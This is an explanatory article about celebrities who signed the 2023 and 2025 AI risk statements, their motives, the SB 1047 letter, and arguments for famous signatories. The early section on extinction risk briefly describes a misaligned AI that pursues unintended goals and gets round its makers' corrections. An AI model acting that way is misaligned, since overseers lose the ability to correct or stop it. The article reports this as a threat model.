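# Actors, musicians and writers as signatories of AI extinction and superintelligence statements

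## The statements and how their signatures were gathered

AI extinction and superintelligence statements are short public texts whose signatories warn that advanced artificial intelligence could end human life or escape human control. AI researchers and the heads of AI companies are usually listed near the top. Actors, musicians and writers have also signed since 2023, and even people who agree about the danger are divided over whether those names help. Most of the argument concerns three texts. The pause letter of March 2023 called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The extinction statement of May 2023 ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on building AI that surpasses everyone at nearly everything, and set conditions for lifting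 it.

Two American non-profits organised the three statements. The Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark of MIT, published the first and the third. It began work in 2014 with the aim of steering powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Its catalogue, *FLI Open Letters*, goes back to 2015 and includes a letter on autonomous weapons with 34,378 signatures. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, directed by Dan Hendrycks, published the second. Its review of the year, *AISN #28*, divides its work into research, field-building (bringing more people into the subject) and advocacy. Its advocacy continued in 2026, when it promised to deliver the signatures on Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a statement led by online video creators, to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

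### Extinction risk and superintelligence

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of every human. People who take it seriously mostly think this could happen in two ways. In the first, someone uses a capable system to make a weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) give an example from 2022, when researchers showed that a model meant to design medicines could generate new biochemical weapons. In the second case, nobody intends harm, but a system comes to pursue goals its makers did not mean to give it and is capable enough to get round their corrections, so they can no longer stop it. Researchers call the mismatch of goals misalignment and the outcome loss of control.

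In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks distinguished the threat that "future AIs" could pose from immediate risks such as malicious use and misinformation. Some signatories now think the danger is much closer. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who signed the extinction statement, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

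The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the term for AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition appears above the text people signed. A program that beats every chess player does not qualify, nor does one that writes better software than any engineer but plans or negotiates worse than a good human. The institute's press release for the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence more loosely, as "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system could meet this looser definition years before it met the stricter one.

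### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute dates the pause letter 22 March 2023, and the press reported it on 29 March. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the halt to be verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused (Kahn 2023). Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. Since few people outside OpenAI knew how GPT-4 worked, the institute suggested judging whether a system was "more powerful" by the amount of computation used to train it, with the pause applying above some threshold.

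The institute said it hoped competing companies would use the time to coordinate. They would work with independent experts to write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit, while policymakers worked on regulators, tracking large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign it.

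The letter had more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, some of them fake. Before the press embargo lifted, the list had included Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. When Gorrell asked the institute about these two names for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Anthony Aguirre, then its vice-president, answered that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name reappeared after the letter spread on Twitter, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared near the top. *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, an Asia Business Daily article drawing on The Guardian, adds two more names: the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who said on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

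People watching at the time said that names went onto the public list when somebody submitted them, and that the organisers deleted false ones as they noticed them. Commenters under *FLI open letter*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, caught the Xi entry partly because it misspelled "People's". One commenter had helped run an earlier petition whose two organisers read each name before posting it, which delayed signatures by an hour or two but kept out a number of fakes. The institute said that people had shared the embargoed letter on social media too early, and that others had "incorrectly and maliciously added" names before it was ready. It stopped displaying new signatures so that vetting could catch up, and it vouched for those near the top, which it had verified directly.

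Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust any of the list, but others still signed. The institute's catalogue later showed 31,810 signatures, and a cached copy from February 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* shows 33,705.

### The extinction statement

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement. Its signatories say that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority for the whole world, as with other dangers to society like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not require companies to stop anything or governments to pass laws. Signatories agree that the risk should be a high priority worldwide, but do not commit themselves to any estimate of how likely extinction is.

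The statement was deliberately vague. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Hendrycks told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private, and that its brevity was meant to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. Altman, for example, signed it even though he had faulted the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) noted that 22 words hardly offered more nuance. Many other leading figures who had not signed the pause letter also signed this one. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it at launch. They came from more than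 two dozen countries, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*.

### Common knowledge as a stated aim

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* opens with the remark that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI. Its stated aims are to overcome this difficulty and to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take those risks seriously. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute used almost the same phrase about people who oppose a rush to superintelligence.

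A group has common knowledge, in the technical sense, of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. Suppose ten engineers in one laboratory each privately think that their work could end in catastrophe, but keep quiet because each supposes that the other nine would laugh. If a friend privately told each of them that the others agreed, they would be better informed but still not safe to speak, because no one could be sure that the others had heard the same thing. A list of signatures on a public website, reported in newspapers, removes that doubt. Each engineer has seen the names, can assume that the others have too, and can speak without expecting to be the only one.

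On this account, a statement's effect comes mostly from its list of signatories rather than its wording. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a 2025 commentary, describes the extinction statement as a statement of principles and "the creation of common knowledge". False names would therefore weaken that common knowledge as well as embarrass the organiser, because readers who suspect that some signatures are invented can no longer assume that other readers trust the rest.

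The phrase "experts and public figures" also shows that both organisers included famous people deliberately. They wanted the public to know that experts and public figures shared a worry. The definition of common knowledge does not cover whether a public figure's worry is worth knowing about.

### Checks and labels in 2023

The Center for AI Safety was more careful with its list than the institute had been in March. It says it verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact". Members of the public could ask to be added through a form on the website, which sent a message to the address they entered. This check shows that a signatory controls the address, which is good evidence of identity if the address belongs to a university department but poor evidence if anyone could have opened the account. Personal contact therefore probably mattered more for well-known people. Altman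 and Gates, who were both falsely listed in March, are on the Center's list.

As it stood on 31 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gave nearly every signatory one of two labels, "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Sam Altman of OpenAI was the only one of the first nine signatories with the second label. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were also chief executives, but both had the first. The Center seems to have sorted people by research background rather than position, since Hassabis and Amodei had been AI researchers before they ran companies and Altman had not.

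The same principle puts the chief technology officers of OpenAI and Microsoft among the other notables. They share the label with the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Martin Hellman, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an institute devoted to the dangers of AI, and the musician Grimes, who appears more than a hundred names down the list. Lex Fridman, best known as a podcast host, is listed as an AI scientist because of a research post at MIT. The labels therefore don't separate signatories who know about AI from those who are only famous. The Center's press release highlights executives, textbook authors, professors and a former president of Estonia, but names no actor, musician or novelist.

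The list has grown since the launch. By November 2026 the Center for AI Safety had changed the page's heading to *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute released its second text on 22 October 2025. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the weeks after the launch, gives that date, and plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, shared the text on a discussion forum that evening. However, the institute's press release is now dated 27 March 2026, and its letters page lists the statement under 22 September 2025.

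The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The text does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how public support would be measured, or which authority would enforce the ban. The press release has "prohibition" in its headline, but Russell, a signatory, denied in a comment printed below it that this was a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* places the statement between its two predecessors, since the signatories demand more than a place on a list of priorities but would leave companies free to keep building ordinary AI.

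People could also sign the superintelligence statement for a wider range of reasons than the 2023 extinction statement. Its introduction lists concerns including economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and dignity, national security and "potential human extinction". Someone who fears for jobs or civil liberties but thinks extinction far-fetched could sign it in good conscience, though not the extinction statement.

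The institute gathered names in two stages. Before the launch, it assembled a group of prominent people and published comments from some of them in the press release, along with a US opinion poll. Hardin names AI researchers such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two conservative media figures, a former US national security adviser, five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. In the second stage, anyone could sign on the statement's own website or through a parallel petition run by Ekō, a campaign group. According to plex, the Ekō route seemed to involve less checking and to keep names private, while still counting toward the total.

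Reports at the launch counted between about 700 and a little over 800 signatories. The higher figure comes from Gadget Review's *AI Godfathers Lead Global Revolt to Pause Superintelligence Before Humanity Loses Control*. By that evening the institute had announced more than 15,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000, and the institute's own newsletter almost 65,000.

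Later signature counts conflict. A June 2026 copy of the Future of Life Institute's letters page appeared to show 134,015 signatures, but a July 2026 copy of the statement's own website shows 71,390, of which 5,000 came through Ekō. The larger number may include partner petitions that the smaller one leaves out, or the counter on the statement's website may have stopped updating, but both explanations are guesses. By either count, the prominent people who signed before the launch make up about 1% of signatories or less.

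With so many names to check, the Future of Life Institute uses a different method from the Center's. It says that every published signature on its letters generally goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and review by a staff member. It marks a signature as verified only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration of having signed. On the superintelligence statement's website, signatories also look at the details and linked accounts of other signatories and judge whether they are real, and an algorithm uses those judgments to filter out fakes.

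Signatories also rate each other for notability. A second algorithm combines many comparisons between pairs of names into a single ranking, and the public list shows the names rated most notable first. The Center had sorted its signatories roughly by whether they did research on AI. The 2025 ranking places AI scientists and actors together, so a scientist's expertise counts only as far as other signatories find it notable.

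## The actors, musicians and writers who signed, and their reasons

People known mainly as actors, musicians, writers or other artists make up about 1% of the names on the 2023 list and probably not a much larger share of the 2025 list. Several of them have signed more than one text about AI.

### The 2023 list

The simplest way to count the artists who signed the extinction statement is to include anyone whose description beside their name begins with author, actor or musician. This excludes professors who have also written popular books. In October 2024 the Center for AI Safety's page listed about 690 names, about 380 of them under "Other Notable Figures". Five of those 380 fit the rule. Two are performers, the musician Grimes and the actor and director Ramy Youssef. The other three are the writers Sam Harris, who also hosts a podcast; David Kushner, a journalist at Rolling Stone; and Brian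 Christian, whose book *The Alignment Problem* is about getting AI systems to do what people intend.

The five names make up 1.3% of the notable figures and 0.7% of the whole list. Performers alone make up about one name in 350. A broader definition could add five more people. Bill McKibben is famous for his books on climate change but is listed as a scholar at Middlebury College, Nathan Chappell is an executive with "author" among his titles, and three others are journalists or editors. Including them would double the count but still leave it under 3% of the notable figures. Most of the notable figures are professors of other subjects or company executives. The category also includes a former prime minister of Nepal and an Apollo 9 astronaut.

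The Center does not seem to have sought out artists. According to TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn*, any AI scientist or notable figure could add their name, which is how Grimes and Harris ended up on a list full of people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Center did not display the artists prominently either. In January 2026, the fifty names its page showed first included no actors or musicians. It published no comments from the artists, so their reasons for signing that particular sentence are mostly guesswork.

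### The 2025 names

The Future of Life Institute publicized the artists who signed its statement much more. Hardin's press release mentions the musician will.i.am, Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who counts as a writer because of his popular books. The institute's newsletter added Grimes, the singer Kate Bush and the actor Natasha Lyonne. Press reports from the launch name mostly the same people. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* mentions Grimes, will.i.am and Harari, and The Independent mentions Bush.

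That makes seven artists, or 1% of the roughly 700 names first reported and about 0.5% of the more than 1,300 that Gizmodo soon counted. The true share must be somewhat higher, because organisers and reporters name people readers will recognise, and a novelist with a small following could easily have signed without being mentioned. But artists would make up even 5% of the list at launch only if about thirty more had signed unnoticed.

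Artists make up a much larger share of the people the institute chose to mention. Excluding the institute's own officers, Hardin names 25 signatories, of whom four (16%) are artists. The newsletter names 19, of whom five (26%) are artists. An actor or musician who signed therefore had a far better chance than a computer scientist of appearing in the institute's publicity. No artist was among the ten names that visitors to the statement's own website saw first, although most of the ten were famous for something other than AI research. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* lists them as three AI researchers, two businessmen, two conservative commentators, a former national security adviser, a retired admiral and a former congressman.

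These figures exclude Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Hardin calls them "digital safety advocates", which describes a cause they support but not why most people know their names. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien, 2025), opens with the couple and gives their titles but doesn't mention any work on digital safety. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* calls them former royals and later refers to "celebrity signatories". Transformer had no obvious reason to belittle the list, since the institute gives money to its publisher. It makes sense to follow the press and count the couple as famous signatories, because they bring fame to the list, whatever they have learned about online harm. They are not creative signatories, though Meghan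 acted on television before her marriage. With them included, famous artists and royals make up 24% of the people in the press release.

### What worried them

Three of the seven artists gave their reasons for signing in the press release, as did Prince Harry. Their worries differ, and some match the statement's introduction and two conditions more closely than others.

| Signatory | Worry in the comment | Fit with the text |
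|---|---|---|
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt, actor | AI that imitates people, grooms children, hooks users on junk and sells advertising | Loose. Companies can do all this with ordinary AI, which the prohibition would not touch |
| Stephen Fry, actor and broadcaster | A power that people could neither understand nor control | Close. Control is part of the first condition |
| Yuval Noah Harari, historian and author | Damage to the basic workings of human civilisation | Fairly close. The introduction lists losses of freedom, dignity and control |
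| Prince Harry (not an artist) | AI that replaces people, with no second chance to get it right | Fairly close. The introduction mentions obsolescence and disempowerment |

Gordon-Levitt's comment differs from the others. He wanted AI tools that cure diseases and strengthen national security, and objected to the rest of what the companies were making. He said the big companies use "superintelligence" to mean imitating humans, grooming children and serving ads, which is not the definition given above the statement's text. A company could permanently give up superintelligence, keep selling a chatbot that harms teenagers, and still fully comply with what he signed. Gizmodo noted that he had already written a New York Times opinion piece against Meta's chatbots, so he was concerned about harm to children before he commented.

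He did know what the statement was for. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* reported a video in which he went through both conditions: first prove that superintelligence is safe, then make sure that the public wants it. He also complained that the companies were bringing about this future "without permission". This complaint probably links his two sets of worries. The condition of public support is as much about who gets to decide as about danger, and someone who thinks that companies have already forced bad products on people has a reason to insist on it before they build anything stronger.

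Fry and Harari address the statement's subject more directly, but want more than it demands. Fry called superintelligence "by far a frontier too far" and said it would by definition be beyond understanding and control. If he is right, scientists could never honestly agree that it was controllable, and a conditional prohibition would in practice last forever. Harari thought superintelligence "completely unnecessary", which is also a reason never to build it. It is hard to see what could satisfy Fry, whereas a company could meet Stuart Russell's request for adequate safety measures and then build superintelligence.

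None of the four comments includes the word "extinction", though Harari and Prince Harry may have meant it when they spoke of breaking civilisation and of having no second chance. Russell and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, did use the word in their comments. The artists' remarks are decent evidence that they opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that they would have agreed with the Center's sentence from two years earlier, which was only about extinction.

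Of the artists in the two counts, only Grimes signed both statements. Neither the institute's press release nor its newsletter includes her reasons for signing, or those of will.i.am, Bush or Lyonne.

### Ties and interests

Two of the musicians use AI in their own work. A few months before she signed the extinction statement, Grimes invited people to make songs with an AI version of her voice and set up a platform for it. Uproxx's *AI Enthusiast Grimes Acknowledges That Artificial Intelligance Poses A ‘Risk Of Extinction’* mentions the first resulting collaboration, with the musician Kito, and her wish for people to keep using her voice after her death. Three years later, in Fortune's *Grimes says AI can make music* (2026), she continued to support the technology but said that humans must still tell the story. O'Brien says will.i.am has "otherwise embraced AI in music creation".

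This interest is consistent with signing. A program that sings in Grimes's voice is far from superintelligence, and neither statement would stop anyone from using it. If anything, the interest makes their signatures a little more convincing, because a musician who wants people to enjoy AI songs has nothing obvious to gain from telling them that AI might kill them. It also rules out a general dislike of AI as their reason for signing.

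Gordon-Levitt has closer ties to the industry. His wife, Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board before the 2023 upheaval in which Sam Altman briefly lost his job as chief executive. O'Brien mentions this without drawing a conclusion. Gordon-Levitt may have heard more than most actors about how an AI company makes decisions. He may also have taken a side in a quarrel with one of the companies the statement is aimed at. His comments don't show which matters more, but readers who think of him as an ordinary member of the public who happens to be famous should know about the connection.

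He also has a film to promote. In the month of the statement, TheWrap reported that he would direct Rachel McAdams in a thriller about AI. He wrote the script with Kieran Fitzgerald, and Lyonne shares the credit for the story. Public alarm about AI might help the film, but this seems a small motive, given that he had been campaigning on AI since at least 2024.

Bush, Fry and Lyonne also had a separate dispute with AI companies over money and consent. By December 2024 Bush and Fry had joined a petition of more than 36,000 creative workers against training AI on their work without a licence, according to The Express Tribune's *Kate Bush campaigns against generative AI* (2024). Lyonne led a group of more than 420 people in entertainment who urged the American government not to loosen copyright law for AI companies, as CBS News' *Hundreds of actors and Hollywood insiders sign open letter* reported.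 The superintelligence statement would not get these artists paid, because it doesn't mention training data and companies could keep selling every model already trained on their songs and films. Artists in this position might still be tempted to sign anything that makes life harder for the companies.

Letters that are only about copyright or the use of artists' work do not belong in the counts, because they are not warnings about extinction or loss of control. Examples are Lyonne's letter, a petition whose signatories included members of ABBA and Radiohead (Fortune, 2024), and a letter in which 200 musicians, including Billie Eilish, protested against an "assault on human creativity".

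All these interests, including that of an actor with a thriller in production, look modest beside those of some other signatories of the extinction statement. Altman and Demis Hassabis were running companies that built the technology they warned about, and they stood to gain or lose a great deal from how governments responded.

### Hollywood's letter on SB 1047

Between the two statements, artists issued a warning of their own over a California bill. Senate Bill 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against disasters such as a severe cyberattack or a pandemic. Developers would also have had to keep a way of shutting their models down and share their safety plans with the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin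 Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it.

On 24 September, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published a letter urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) also lists Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Mark Ruffalo and the songwriter Diane Warren. Leaders of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, signed too. Some of the signatories also signed the AI statements. Youssef had already signed the extinction statement, and Gordon-Levitt signed the superintelligence statement a year later. The bill's supporters counted more than 180 artists who backed it by the time of Newsom's decision, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

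The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* called this letter the first organised effort by celebrities to promote AI regulation beyond the direct interests of entertainment. A person in touch with the celebrities told the outlet that one of the signatories had written it. For the 2023 and 2025 statements, non-profits supplied the text and the artists added their names. The Center for AI Safety also backed the California bill.

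The artists wrote that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction, citing a letter from more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies who warned of biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. "We voted for you," they told Newsom, and asked him to stand up for everyone's wellbeing over that of a few Silicon Valley giants. Many of them had backed him against a recall vote in 2021, and The Verge found that J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. The actors spoke as voters and donors and left the technical claim to people from the AI companies, unlike in a mixed list, where actors and researchers appear to vouch for the same claim.

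Individual signatories and other performers who backed the bill had reasons as varied as those in 2025. Ruffalo wanted "a modicum of oversight" before harm was done. Gordon-Levitt wanted companies to move as fast as they could while taking care not to break anything. Jason George, a television actor on the union's board, compared Geoffrey Hinton to the physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*. The comedian Adam Conover posted a video in support. He thought much of the talk of a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the billionaires who run the industry were causing real risks. He could therefore support a bill about safeguards, though he would have had trouble supporting a statement about extinction.

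Newsom had just signed two bills that the union had pushed for, protecting performers against digital copies of themselves. The letter's signatories thanked him for those and said that SB 1047 was about "protecting everyone". The Verge largely accepted that they were concerned about catastrophe rather than their own jobs. It noted that the union was tracking 18 other AI bills, mainly on issues such as digital replicas and copyright, and that SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had supported outside its own trade. Its source, who was hardly neutral, said that many of the celebrities had read the whole bill and had views on particular provisions.

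*SB 1047 our side of the story*, an essay by a supporter of the bill, is less flattering. It says a separate letter from the union sounded as if it came from people who feared that AI would copy their voices and take their jobs, and who would back almost any law against it. Both accounts may well be true, since a union exists to protect its members' work and some of those members can also fear a pandemic made with AI. The bill contained nothing on digital replicas or acting jobs, so signing purely out of self-interest would have been ineffective.

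Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, five days after the letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), his main complaint was that the bill covered only large and expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", and that a central question was whether to regulate by a model's cost and computing power or by its actual risks. These objections concerned how the bill worked, and the famous signatories had no answers to them beyond those Wiener and his expert supporters already had.

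The letter may have influenced Newsom's thinking. He had told the Los Angeles Times a week earlier that with a bill like this it "depends on who the last person on the call was". But most of the AI industry opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress, and he had already said he was worried about California losing its lead in AI. According to The Verge's source, some of the celebrities suspected before the veto that he had signed the two replica bills so publicly to distract from the one he meant to reject. In the autumn of 2025 he signed a different AI safety bill, SB 53, which requires AI companies to be open about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a way to report serious incidents.

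## The case that famous names strengthen an expert warning

People who welcome famous signatories argue that famous names draw attention to a warning, that they make it easier for others to speak up, and that everyone should have a say in whether companies build superintelligence. None of these arguments depends on the others or requires an actor to know anything about AI.

### Attention

Max Tegmark made this argument when the Future of Life Institute released the superintelligence statement. O'Brien quotes him as saying that "in the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds", but that the criticism had now "gone very mainstream". He hoped to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in.

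Researchers arguing with each other were unlikely to get governments to act, because governments respond to voters, and far more voters have heard of Prince Harry than of Yoshua Bengio. If a news report opens with the prince and goes on to the computer scientists, some people will read a warning that they would never have looked for. This suggests that the most useful signatories are those whose followers are unlikely to know about the warning. O'Brien describes the inclusion of the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Donald Trump's movement, few of whose members were likely to be following Bengio. A technology podcaster would bring in fewer new people, because most of the audience would already know about the dispute.

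In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Tegmark cited human cloning as a precedent. He said it could have made somebody a lot of money, but scientists and the public found it disgusting, and the stigma eventually led to a ban. On this account, disapproval has to spread well beyond scientists before it can stop a profitable technology. The comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because human cloning never had an industry the size of today's AI companies behind it.

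The celebrities did not displace the warning in this interview, though that is an obvious worry with famous signatories. The host, Marco Werman, mentioned them and then let Tegmark explain why a more intelligent species tends to control a less intelligent one, and why nobody could just unplug a superintelligence. But the headline is about Nobel laureates, so the programme might well have invited Tegmark without any actors on the list. Werman also named Barack Obama as a signatory, which other reports from the launch do not. He may have been thinking of Susan Rice, who signed and had been Obama's national security adviser.

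The Center for AI Safety went further than Tegmark and thought that the breadth of the 2025 list, together with polling, showed that opinions were changing. Critics used to dismiss worries about superintelligence for lack of scientific and public support. The list alone is weak evidence of change, because the institute chose whom to approach before the launch, and many of those people could have held the same views two years earlier without anyone asking them.

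### Common knowledge

When the extinction statement came out, Dan Hendrycks told the New York Times that there was "a very common misconception, even in the A.I. community" that only "a handful of doomers" were worried (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He said many people would admit to concerns in private. Both organisers said they aimed to create common knowledge, which would correct that misconception.

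Mark Granovetter's sociology paper *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how a group can stay quiet even when most of its members would like to act. It gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In one example, a crowd of 100 has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and the rest follow in turn until everyone is rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, only the first person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical.

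The same arithmetic applies to speaking up. Suppose the ten worried engineers from the earlier example have thresholds too. One will speak whatever the others do, three will speak once three people have spoken, and the remaining six have thresholds of 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first engineer speaks and nobody follows, because the others are all waiting for at least three people to speak. Now suppose two prominent people outside the laboratory sign a public warning.

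| Stage | Who speaks | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The first engineer and the two prominent signers | 3 |
| Second | The three engineers with threshold 3 | 6 |
| Third | The engineers with thresholds 4, 5 and 6 | 9 |
| Fourth | The engineers with thresholds 7, 8 and 9 | 12 |

All ten engineers have now spoken without changing their minds about the danger. One prominent signer would not have been enough, because the total would have stopped at two.

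The example assumes that engineers count an outsider's voice as much as a colleague's. Granovetter allowed for unequal influence, such as by letting a friend's example count twice as much as a stranger's. His idea can be extended to fame. If each of *k* outsiders counts as much as *w* colleagues, the chain starts only if 1 + *kw* is at least 3. It takes four actors if the engineers count each one as half a colleague, but only one eminent scientist if they count that scientist as two colleagues. If actors count for nothing, they cannot start the chain however many there are.

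Actors have an advantage as early signers because no AI company can sack them and no colleague is likely to think less of their research. But engineers know this, so they learn very little about their own position from seeing an actor sign. They learn that it is safe to speak when a colleague speaks out and keeps her job.

The events of 2023 fit the model fairly well, but scientists took the lead. According to Roose, the Center first shared the extinction statement with a few high-profile experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and it then reached the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed. Famous artists may matter more to people outside the laboratories, such as a politician who worries that the subject sounds like science fiction. In Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, two people who had helped to fund research on the danger explain why they signed in 2025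 after holding off on earlier appeals for a pause. They may have been waiting for others to sign, but they may equally have preferred the new text or become more worried.

A stalled chain can also restart without outside help. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups whose members sometimes act before enough others have, or hold back when enough have. A small amount of this randomness could set off groups that had seemed unable to start, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. A few engineers who voice their worries early might therefore restart the chain without the two prominent signers, who would only have sped it up. Neither paper measures the thresholds of real people, so the argument shows only what early names could do, and its supporters need to show more than that.

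The common-knowledge argument also explains why both statements were so short. Hendrycks told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". In threshold terms, each extra demand gives somebody a reason not to sign, and the next signer may have been waiting for that person.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn the superintelligence statement into a sensible law. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who signed the statement, collected the replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent because people learn from them that others care and can then work out specific plans. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters he thought were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".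 Mowshowitz wrote that creating common knowledge "does not have to involve asking for a concrete short-term particular policy".

He had learned this partly from the pause letter, which did ask for one. He declined to sign it in 2023 but was glad it existed, and he now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He says opponents have spent years using it to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they all must have wanted that particular pause.

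This seems a good answer to the complaint that a statement has no plan, as long as somebody produces one afterwards. Tegmark began one in a debate with Ball, published as Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He proposed that companies should have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system would stay under control, much as drug companies must show that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who had signed the statement, admitted that turning it into effective policy would not be easy, but was glad to have helped create common knowledge that "many well-informed people" opposed a race to superintelligence. A list of AI researchers can create that knowledge. Adding actors makes it common knowledge that some famous people agree, but readers still have to decide whether those people are well informed.

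### A say in the decision

The superintelligence statement calls for the prohibition to stay in place until there is "strong public buy-in", even if scientists all agree that the technology is safe. Tegmark told The World that "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco" should not make this decision, and that it was "something everybody needs to have a say in". In the debate with Ball, he objected to building superintelligence without knowing "that people even want it".

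The argument is that superintelligence would irreversibly change everyone's life, so people should have a say in whether to build it, and having a say takes no expertise. A surgeon knows far more than her patient about an operation but still needs the patient's consent. So if the question is whether people want superintelligence, Natasha Lyonne's answer counts for as much as Geoffrey Hinton's. Tegmark also mentioned religious leaders who signed out of concern for human dignity, a subject on which computer scientists have no special authority.

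A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met such conditions. Probably none has. Tegmark's answer depends on treating superintelligence as a new species rather than another invention like the internet. Someone who expects superintelligence to be an unusually good piece of software will find the demand for consent excessive. Still, some people in the industry seem to have expected the public to matter. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo remembered hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because people might otherwise stop the company from building it.

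Artists can add that AI already affects their work and likenesses. This gives musicians and actors a strong claim to be heard on training data and digital replicas. It gives them less of a claim on superintelligence, which might make accountants obsolete as well as singers.

If everyone's consent counts equally, it is fair to ask why the institute publicised actors instead of bus drivers. *Do celebrities make policy*, an article in The Political Quarterly, describes celebrities as "unelected and unaccountable". Monbiot (2013) reported a more specific complaint about the musician Bono's campaigns against poverty in Africa. Activists told him that Bono and others like him had taken up political space that Africans might have filled themselves. World leaders treated Bono as the representative of the poor, so they did not invite the poor to speak.

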